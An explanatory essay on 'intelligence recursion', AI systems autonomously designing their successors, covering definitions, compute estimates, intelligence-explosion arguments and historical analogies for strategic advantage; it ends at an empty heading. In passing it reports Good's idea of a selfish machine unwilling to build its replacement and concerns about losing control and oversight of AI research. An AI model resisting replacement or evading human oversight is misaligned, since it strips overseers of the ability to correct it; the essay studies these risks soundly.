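# Intelligence recursion as a strategic prize: AI that develops its own successors

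## Background: how AI systems are built, and the idea that they could build their successors

Intelligence recursion is AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves, with many of them designing the next generation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the idea and described it as tempting to states. A country whose AI systems improved fast enough might reach superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and leave its rivals behind. The idea that machines might design better machines dates to the 1950s, when nobody could describe the design work in any detail. The work is easier to describe now because thousands of people do it for a living.

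### How developers build a leading model

A leading AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. The developer then runs an enormous quantity of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. The model's abilities come from a vast number of these small corrections, and nobody writes in the rules of grammar or the facts of geography. This process, called a training run, can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which was written by researchers from universities and companies such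 as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A training run needs compute, data and algorithms. Compute is computing power, which in practice comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The data are text, images, code and whatever else the developer can collect or generate. The algorithms determine the layout of the network, how its weights are adjusted and the order in which the data go in.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate how fast these inputs have grown over the past decade. Each year, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, and developers invested about 2.5 times as much money. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. These rates multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold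 yearly growth in "effective compute". They warn that all these estimates are uncertain and that the figure for algorithms may be too low, since some estimates for recent models are closer to six than three. The first two rates come from chip factories and investors, while the third comes from AI researchers. Their work on algorithms is the core of software progress, which is the improvement that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods on the same stock of chips.

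After its first training run, a model can continue a text but is not very useful for work. Developers therefore train it further, partly on demonstrations by human experts and increasingly by trial and feedback. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task, a program checks which ones succeeded, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successes more likely. Chan and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check answers quickly. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment, and they leave open how well the method will work there. Developers have a strong reason to find out, because internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028.

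The finished model is a file of numbers, so unlike a human expert, it can be copied onto many machines and all the copies can run at once. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system's memory can be copied too, so a copy that has picked up useful experience can be duplicated with that experience intact. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems did research at expert level and needed about as much compute to run as they do now. If expert-level research took a hundred times more compute per worker, the workforce would be a hundred times smaller.

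### What AI researchers do all day

Researchers at these companies spend much of their time testing ideas for the next training run, such as a new filter for the training text, a change to the rule that adjusts the weights, or a new set of practice problems for the trial-and-feedback stage. To test an idea, they write the code, train one small model with the change and another without it, and compare the two.

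Experimental results are hard to interpret. An apparent gain may be due to noise or a flawed test, and one coding mistake can make a good idea look worthless, so researchers spend much of the week debugging. Someone then has to decide which changes to test at a larger scale and which to include in the next large training run.

A lot of money depends on that last decision, because a full-scale run ties up a large share of a company's chips for months. Researchers therefore can't try every idea at full size and have to extrapolate from small experiments. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they have already extrapolated successfully from very small scales in some cases, and further research may produce better methods.

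Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to the accumulation of many incremental changes, and much less to rare breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A very large and tireless workforce of AI systems seems well suited to finding hundreds of small improvements, but it is less clear whether it would also find another breakthrough like the transformer.

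Chan and colleagues think that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because nearly all of it happens on computers, much of it has clear measures of success, and AI companies hold unmatched data on how their own staff do it. Success is easier to measure for some of these tasks than for others. A test can show within minutes whether a piece of code runs correctly, but researchers may not know whether an idea deserved a month of scarce chips until the month is over.

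### Human-level AI and superintelligence

An AI system that did all these tasks as well as a competent researcher would be at human level in one occupation. The term human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means something broader. Genewein and colleagues use it for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Existing models already far outperform people at some tasks, so the first system to meet this definition would have uneven abilities and be superhuman at many things.

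Superintelligence is a much higher bar. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets the standard at a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. By their standard, a superintelligence would reliably outperform this group on virtually any problem, in a tenth of the time or less.

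A system could meet the first of these definitions well before it met the third, but they all require breadth. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't count because each is superhuman in only one domain. Consciousness is irrelevant, since for the purposes of his argument Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by what a system does. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would still be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligent system.

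The definition of human-level AI does not imply that superintelligence will follow, so that claim needs a separate argument. The best-known one is about sixty years old.

### Turing's remark and Good's argument

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the prospect in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme on BBC radio. A machine with human capabilities, Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, suggested, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, turned the suggestion into an argument. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote of an "explosion" that would begin once people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one. The version that everyone cites came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First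 Ultraintelligent Machine*. With its unstated step filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could in turn design better ones still, and so on.
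5. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good drew the moral that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Good's argument is valid for one round of design. If humans built the first such machine, and it designs machines better than any human can, then it can design something better than itself. But an explosion requires repeated rounds, and Good assumes without argument that a better designer will always find a still better design, by a worthwhile margin, and find it quickly.

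A series of machines can keep improving and still never pass a certain limit. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, every machine is better than the last, as in Good's argument, but the total improvement never reaches twice the size of the first step.

The time each design takes matters as much. Chalmers considers a machine that needs two years to design a successor 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. That successor designs the next machine in one year, and the one after that takes six months. If the pattern could continue forever, there would be infinitely many generations within four years, though Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop it somewhere. If the gain stayed at 10% but each design took twice as long as the one before because the problems got harder, the designs would take two years, then four, then eight. After five generations, 62 years would have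 passed and the machines would be about 60% more intelligent.

Chalmers restates Good's argument to make such assumptions visible. His premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or deliberate prevention. "Soon after" can mean within decades, which is prudent given that Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

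Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that machines might approach human intelligence but argues that no one has given good reason to expect explosive growth after that. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Even sustained exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would still take twenty years. One possible reply comes from Chalmers, in what Thorstad calls the observational argument. Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, but what he could design was far beyond what they could. This is some evidence that a small increase in ability can greatly improve what someone can design. But the example comes from the first years of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it doesn't address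 Thorstad's worry that ideas become harder to find later.

Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He also thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict.

### The 2025 paper and its setting

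Good did not discuss how fast machines would improve, but speed is almost all that matters to a state competing with others. Rivals would have time to copy machines that improved steadily over thirty years, but might have none if the same improvement took one year.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with this competition in mind. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They write for policymakers and strategists as well as technologists, and they take their models from the Cold War. They cite Turing and Good, but they envisage a large population of AI systems working on their successors rather than the single machine Good imagined.

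Hendrycks and colleagues report that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, had already suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They oppose the plan because satellites could easily spot such a facility, an adversary could attack it, and China would be unlikely to wait for the United States either to succeed or to lose control of what it had made. They also doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger the pause, and some states would pursue an intelligence recursion anyway. They propose deterrence instead, with each power ready to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance and so act as what Chalmers calls a "defeater".

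Chan and colleagues report that by September 2026, the leading AI companies were aiming to automate AI research and were investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The Manhattan Project alone consumed 0.4% of US GDP.

Hendrycks and colleagues think autonomous AI research could be a great enough prize to tempt a government into very large risks, including losing control of the AI systems and provoking an attack by a rival. They also think a government that gave in would probably regret it. This second view could be right even if the first is wrong, since states can fight over a prize that turns out to be worth little.

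## What "intelligence recursion" means

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the term "intelligence recursion" to refine an older one, "recursive self-improvement", which suggests a single machine that edits itself. They define intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development", with "a population of AIs collectively and autonomously designing the next generation".

### The parts of the definition

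"Fully autonomous" means that humans do none of the research. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with today's AI-assisted research, in which people hand much of the work to AI systems but still direct it. The definition covers only research, so people may still make the chips, build the data centres and pay for the electricity. Eth and Davidson, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), draw this line more explicitly by describing AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A remote worker does everything through a computer, so this excludes the technicians who install the servers.

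The word "population" fits how AI systems exist in practice. Because a model can be copied, a developer with one capable AI researcher can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* also describes a process spread over many specialised tools, and treats the idea of a single entity modifying itself into a superintelligence as mythology.

However, today's agents are many instances of the same training, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and he expects them to converge on the same tasks unless something supplies variety. Human researchers disagree about what to try next, which gives a field some protection against shared blind spots. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others address this problem in a definition that Cunningham also quotes. Their "superhuman AI researcher" must have enough diversity of expertise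 to stand in for top researchers with complementary skills. Hendrycks and colleagues set no such condition, so ten thousand copies with identical blind spots would still count as a recursion under their definition, though it would probably work poorly.

The last part of the definition makes the process recursive, because it requires the AI researchers to produce AI systems that then take over the research. A fully automated laboratory that designed batteries would not qualify, because batteries can't do research.

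If they do this by training an entirely new model, they face a version of Good's problem of the selfish machine that would rather not be replaced. The forum discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this route "easy" and self-modification "hard". It claims that only the easy kind risks misalignment, meaning a successor with the wrong goals, and infers that weaker AI systems would have their own reasons to help humans slow down. But a system that rewrites itself could also alter its goals by mistake. Still, the discussion is right that AI researchers in a recursion would inherit human developers' current problem of getting the next system to behave as intended.

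### A million researchers and a tenfold speed-up

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer with one AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which they take to be about the pace of today's systems. The developer copies it 10,000 times. By raw count, the copies equal 1,000,000 human researchers. Each copy does a year of one person's work in less than four days.

Hendrycks and colleagues then suppose that AI development as a whole goes only ten times faster, which would compress a decade of progress into a year. This is cautious, because a million researchers would be hundreds of times the research staff of leading companies, which Chan and colleagues put in the thousands. But a million researchers could still duplicate one another's work or wait for the same chips. Hendrycks and colleagues don't derive the tenfold figure from anything, and the definition of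 recursion doesn't require AI to do research faster than humans do.

Davidson and Houlden, whom Cunningham quotes, reach a similar head count in a different way. They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast. That is equivalent to 900 researchers for every person replaced, or 900,000 at a company with a thousand researchers. The mix of speed and numbers matters because extra copies help only with work that can be done in parallel, while faster copies also help with steps that must be done in order.

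These are thought experiments, so it is fair to ask whether anyone has the chips for a million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues' figure of at least millions comes from how much text AI systems can produce. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone, by their reckoning, has enough compute for running models to generate around 10¹³ tokens a day. For a day of research they use a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives

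10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or about twenty million researchers. They allow the tokens needed for a day's research to be roughly ten times higher or lower, which gives a range from 2 × 10⁶ to 2 × 10⁸. Even the bottom of that range is twice the number in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration.

These estimates also assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. If they cost a hundred times as much, the central figure would fall to 200,000 and the bottom of the range to 20,000. Both figures would be below a million, though still more than the thousands of people these companies employ.

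There are other reasons to think twenty million is too high. The calculation assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to research and none to paying customers. And half a million tokens is how much the models wrote during a run; they may need to write more than that to match an expert's day of work.

However, the workforce would grow. As AI systems become more efficient, each AI researcher needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Chan and colleagues calculate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

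### Terms that people confuse with it

"Recursive self-improvement" is a far more common term than "intelligence recursion", but has no settled meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it, described a "seed AI" in 2007 as a system designed to understand and modify itself. He expected true recursive self-improvement only after such a system had reached significant general intelligence. *ReSI* (2026) cites a finer distinction from Roman Yampolskiy, who separates programs that merely modify themselves from those that improve within a fixed algorithm. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for cases in which each new version is better at improving the versions after it.

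Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "very inclusively". It covers research in which humans still do almost all the work and research in which AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build a new system from scratch, and the gains may explode or quickly fizzle out. This broad usage conveniently leaves "intelligence recursion" free to mean the fully autonomous end of the range.

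The companies also disagree about what the term means, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says has not happened yet. OpenAI's usage, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), includes AI that helps develop more capable AI systems, which can then contribute to further advances. A model that wrote useful training code for its successor might meet OpenAI's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that developers have used models in this supporting role for years.

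An intelligence recursion might cause an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an explosion only if the rounds of improvement are fast enough and do not quickly level off. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The two tests can give different results. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the tenfold speed-up as the modest case, but it seems to meet Chan and colleagues' definition, since three years of progress at the present pace would take less than four months. Chan and colleagues admit that an explosion is tricky to define exactly.

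Self-sustaining acceleration is a narrower concept, which Chan and colleagues take from economists. It describes a state in which AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Because the condition concerns growth in those inputs, a laboratory with a thousand human researchers could meet it as long as it didn't need to hire more. A fully autonomous laboratory would fail it if progress sped up only because the owner kept buying chips. Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for an explosion driven by software alone, but neither strictly requires full autonomy.

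Superintelligence is a level of ability that a recursion might or might not reach. For example, a population of AI systems could run AI research very well and still be very bad at diplomacy. In principle, humans could also build a superintelligence through decades of ordinary research, with AI only as a helper. Hendrycks and colleagues care about recursion because it could produce superintelligence much faster.

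### Four test cases

A project can count as a recursion even if humans set its overall goal and AI systems do everything else. A government that launched a recursion would presumably tell the systems what to build, so if any human goal disqualified a project, no state could ever start a recursion. But people set goals at every level of a research project. Anthropic describes how its employees gain responsibility. Junior staff carry out a task that someone else specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. A project therefore counts as a recursion if humans only ask for a more capable successor and AI systems do the work at every level, but not if humans choose the research directions every month, because they are then doing the job of senior researchers.

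In a borderline case, people do no research but must approve each new generation of AI before it replaces the last one. This probably still counts as intelligence recursion, since approval isn't research, but the process can't move faster than the approvers do. If the AI systems took a week to design a successor and the approvers took three months to examine it, the review would take up more than nine tenths of the time.

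In another case, AI does all the research but each generation gains less than the one before. This is still recursion, though not an explosion, because the definition depends only on who does the work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead uses a "reproduction number", which compares the extra research productivity from each improvement with the growing difficulty of the next one. In a simplified example, if the first gain is 10 points and the reproduction number is 0.8, the next gains are 8 and 6.4 points, and the total approaches 50. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the next gains are 12 and 14.4 points, and they keep growing. Only the second case would be self-amplifying in the paper's sense, even if AI did all the research in both. The first might still be very valuable to a state, depending on how far it got before the gains faded.

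The Darwin Gödel Machine is closest to the old picture of a program that improves itself. Its theoretical ancestor, the Gödel Machine, could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searched for rewrites, once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are hard to find for real software. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) explains that the Darwin version still modifies itself, but it tests whether a rewritten version performs better instead of requiring a proof.

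The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the program that gives a language model its instructions and tools, but the model's weights stay fixed. The system therefore finds better ways to use the current generation of AI but does not design the next one, so it is not an intelligence recursion. It may well be recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, because a version that writes better code should also be better at rewriting itself.

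Similar systems now do AI research. *ReSI* describes one, AIDE², in which each accepted rewrite of a research agent becomes the agent that the next round edits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says that self-improving systems show promise in coding, but that it is unclear how well their loops can make frontier AI research more efficient. If a research agent could design and train a better model, and that model then ran the next round, the fixed-model objection would no longer apply.

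The remaining case is AI that doubles the pace of research under human direction, which may already be happening. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, suggests in response that the tasks are very often specified by human researchers, who follow objectives decided by human managers.

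The essay therefore calls this "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input to better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make more and stronger iron, and railways carried the materials for new track. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and develops its own successor, which as far as the author knows has never happened. The author works for an AI company, so has an obvious interest in classing present practice as weak recursion, and opposes a ban on it. But it still matters who specified the tasks, and if people did, the doubled pace is not an intelligence recursion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records the same disagreement among observers, some of whom see the early stages of Good's feedback loop while others see something more mundane.

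### Whether full autonomy is the threshold that matters

A yes-or-no definition of intelligence recursion puts a laboratory with one remaining human researcher in the same class as a laboratory that uses AI to tidy its code. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., October 2026), from the non-profit research organisation RAND, instead proposes a taxonomy of the activities through which AI contributes to its own improvement. An analyst can use a taxonomy like this to describe what a laboratory does without first deciding whether it counts as intelligence recursion.

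Sarma and colleagues find that AI now writes most new code at several leading companies, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A company could hand one of those last two jobs to AI well before the other. They also list measures that nobody reports systematically, such as the share of research that is automated, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, and how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. All of these can rise gradually. A government trying to judge how close a rival is would learn more from them than from news that recursion had not begun.

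In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also describe a range, from systems that revise their own outputs, to systems that train on data they generate, to systems that conduct AI research. In a line that Salvaggio quotes, they argue that every such loop amounts to a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's signal is a test result. Full recursion would need a signal that is much harder to supply, one that could replace the judgement of the people who decide what is worth testing.

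Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which Cunningham quotes, show why full autonomy is a doubtful measure of strategic advantage. At "adequacy", AI systems can just barely keep a field going without any humans. At "parity", removing all the AI systems would slow the field more than removing all the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up. Suppose two rival laboratories are both at adequacy, and only one sends its researchers home. By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, only that laboratory is running a recursion, yet the other makes faster progress. A state seeking strategic advantage would therefore keep its researchers until supremacy.

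Large gains in speed don't require full autonomy. If AI systems did nine tenths of the work instantly and humans did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster, the speed-up Hendrycks and colleagues suppose for a recursion. Full autonomy also might not bring an explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that even a fully autonomous process would lead to runaway improvement. Rivals have to fear the pace of progress, which the definition of a recursion doesn't specify.

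Full autonomy matters more for human control. While people still choose the research directions, they have a reason to understand what the AI systems are doing and an opportunity to object. Chan and colleagues warn that as humans withdraw from the work, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. *Iron Makes Iron* defends weak recursion but supports laws against letting AI develop its successors with little or no human oversight.

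Enforcing such a law, or acting on a threat of sabotage, would require some way to tell when the threshold had been crossed. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that AI research is unlikely to be automated in one recognisable event, and that nearly all of the automation will happen out of public view. A rival government might be able to count the chips in a data centre and notice that new models were arriving faster, but would find it much harder to tell whether people were still choosing the experiments.

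## Why it is called a prize unlike a weapon or an economic lead

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's recursion would threaten a government more than an ordinary new weapon would. They describe superintelligence as "not merely a new weapon" but a way to speed up all later military innovation. Unlike a country that had only invented a better missile, a country with superintelligence would be far better than any other at developing weapons, and could develop a new one whenever its rivals found an answer to the last.

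### Superweapons and two levels of dominance

A superweapon is a weapon so far beyond existing defences that it changes the balance of power. The blogger thezvi summarises the possibilities in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* as advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyberweapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects further suggestions from other writers, including new biological weapons, much better missile defences, and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy.

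Most of these superweapons are extrapolations from what armies already have or want. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, expects this because an early superintelligence would probably reach technologies people already foresee before any that nobody has imagined. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, though he got the mechanism wrong. If superweapons are foreseeable, they are easier to take seriously, but rivals also have some idea of what to prepare for.

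Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of dominance. A state with subnuclear dominance could defeat its rivals in any conflict short of nuclear war. The rivals would still have their nuclear arsenals, so the dominant state couldn't threaten their survival without risking its own. A state with a strategic monopoly would have complete dominance, including the power to override a rival's nuclear deterrent. Drone swarms and cyberweapons might be enough for subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would also require a way to stop nuclear retaliation, which is much harder.

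The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already introduced a similar idea, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to the book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom asks whether a single AI project, possibly a small company, could reach that level, while Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on states.

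Bostrom also separates having the advantage from using it. A project could be strong enough to create a "singleton", his term for a world with one decision-maker at the top, but choose not to. pimpale rejects this separation and counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. By that standard, a plague that would kill 99% of humanity gives a democracy no decisive advantage, because no democracy would release it.

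Even an extremely capable AI might not give anyone an advantage of this kind. KatjaGrace points out that AI could outperform humanity while many parties controlled copies of it. If a company sold superintelligence to every government, they might all become richer without any of them becoming dominant. The strategic prize therefore depends on one state having sole access to the system, or to a much better version of it.

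### How recursion is supposed to differ

The table compares a typical weapon and a typical economic lead with recursion as its proponents describe it.

| | New weapon | Economic lead | Intelligence recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is good for | One kind of fighting | Almost everything | Almost everything |
| Whether it reinforces itself | No | Slowly, through investment | Yes, as AI designs better AI |
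| How quickly it takes effect | Soon after deployment | Over decades | Over months or a few years |
| How it multiplies | Factories build more units | Firms build more factories | The owner copies a file |
| How rivals respond | They copy or counter it | They buy, imitate and catch up | They supposedly fall too far behind |

A weapon's advantage shrinks as opponents adapt. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how both armies in Ukraine use decoys that imitate the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment, so that the enemy wastes ammunition on them. An economic lead is harder to counter, but a country that profits from its lead by selling advanced machines also shares it, because customers can use the machines and competitors can take them apart.

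Recursion is supposed to give an advantage as broad as an economic lead, but how well this claim is supported depends on how far the recursion goes. If it produces superintelligence, the advantage is broad by definition, because superintelligence covers nearly every field, including weapons design. But recursion itself automates only one occupation, AI research. Proponents have to assume that AI systems that excel at AI research will produce successors that also excel at physics and logistics. This is plausible because developers already train a single model on text from every field, but it isn't guaranteed.

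Proponents argue that a lead in AI reinforces itself, and their argument derives from Good's. Amadori and colleagues report the belief that once AI systems do the research, progress compounds exponentially and any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. But exponential growth alone does not widen the leader's relative lead. Suppose two laboratories each double the capability of their AI every three months, and one is three months ahead. The leader's AI is twice as capable as its rival's today and will still be twice as capable in five years. For the ratio to grow, the leader has to improve at a faster rate than the rival, or both laboratories' doubling times have to keep shortening.

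The speed is mostly an assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues do not derive their tenfold speed-up. pimpale notes that when Bostrom wrote, many people imagined AI as a hand-written program that could rewrite itself within hours or weeks. But language models need long training runs, so pimpale expects the step from human level to strong superintelligence to take months or years. Several projects could then be going through that step at the same time, and none would necessarily have a massive lead.

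Copyability has the best support, since a trained model is a file that its owner can run on as many chips as it has, which would let a leader multiply its AI workforce overnight. But copyability also makes the lead easier to lose, because a thief can copy the file too, though the thief would need a great many chips to run the model at scale. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's guide, one reader observed that a country defecting from a shared nuclear project has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, whereas one defecting from a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives.

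### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It stayed far ahead for some years afterward, and pimpale puts the window for a strike without massive retaliation in the late 1940s to mid-1950s. Some hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war before the window closed, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower balked at the number of dead, remarking that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The monopoly also didn't make the Soviet Union obedient, since Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

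One explanation is that the bomb wasn't powerful enough. A reader of KatjaGrace's guide pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, Walker instead credits "quintessentially human considerations" and suggests that a dominant AI system might face few such barriers.

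Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable reply to either explanation. If the bombs were too few and too crude, a state with superintelligence could design better weapons. If leaders recoiled from killing millions of people, they might be more willing to use a cyberweapon that disabled an army's command systems and killed almost nobody. Having the bomb also didn't help a state invent the next weapon. At the tenfold pace they suppose, a four-year monopoly on recursion would produce forty years' worth of AI progress.

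The reply weakens the nuclear case as an objection, but it also means that the case provides little evidence about whether a recursion would bring dominance. The case does show that a government may have a large military advantage and find no acceptable way to use it.

A government might also have trouble knowing that it was ahead. When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive samples from the explosion. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe their monopoly was over until they saw more intelligence. The Modern War Institute's essay argues that superintelligence is unlikely to leave a comparable trace, and that people may take a while to agree that they have built it.

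Threats only work on people who believe them. pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, such as a nuclear arsenal, from covert ones that rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. A state can coerce others with a public capability without ever using it. A secret flaw in a rival's software becomes worthless as soon as the rival repairs it, so the attacker can't reveal it as a threat and has to decide whether to use it.

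### Britain, electricity and the case for spreading technology

Britain's industrial lead resembles intelligence recursion more than the bomb does, because steam power and machinery raised output in many trades at once. The lead lasted for decades and helped Britain build an empire. But the technology spread, even though Britain long banned skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater left for the United States in 1789, having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning machine. By the early twentieth century, the United States and Germany had overtaken Britain in major industries such as steel.

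The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the most developed argument that such technologies normally behave this way. Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and delivers most of its benefit when people redesign other things around it. Factory owners gained very little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor.

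Ding and Dafoe find a similar delay in military use. Engineers produced the key electrical inventions in the 1870s and 1880s. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and its military uses kept growing over the next two decades, eventually including wireless communication, searchlights, submarine propulsion and the aiming of guns. None of these transformed warfare on its own. Electricity also strengthened armies indirectly by making the factories that supplied them more productive.

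The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for its armed forces to take full advantage of electricity. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) extends the argument to whole economies. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) concludes that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI. States gain more from training large numbers of engineers and spreading the technology through the economy than from inventing it first. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to do this. On his view, a country that achieved recursion first could still fall behind one that used ordinary AI throughout its economy.

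Ding and Dafoe argue that leads do not always disappear, because countries with a weak industrial base can't absorb the technology even when they have access to it. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they expect that AI could produce lasting gaps in power, but the two groups disagree about where the gaps would come from and how long they would take to open.

If earlier technologies spread slowly mainly because trained people were scarce, AI systems that could do an engineer's work might remove that obstacle, but if the delay came from rebuilding factories and reorganising armies, millions of AI engineers would help much less. Ding's evidence is therefore strongest against the idea that a recursion would transform a country's whole industrial and military strength within months. It is much weaker against the idea that a recursion would quickly produce cyberweapons, which need hardly any new factories.

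Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed to KatjaGrace's guide, argues that technology also spreads because an inventor usually earns more by selling it widely than by hoarding it, although states at war may keep it within their own coalition. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget could outcompete the rest of the world on its own only with something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which he considers unlikely.

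That is a strong objection to the idea that a small company could take over the world, but it is weaker when applied to a large state, which starts with far more resources. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would match everyone else combined if its productivity tripled and theirs stayed the same. Tripling a whole economy's productivity would be extraordinarily difficult, but it is a far smaller increase than 10,000-fold.

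### The conquistadors

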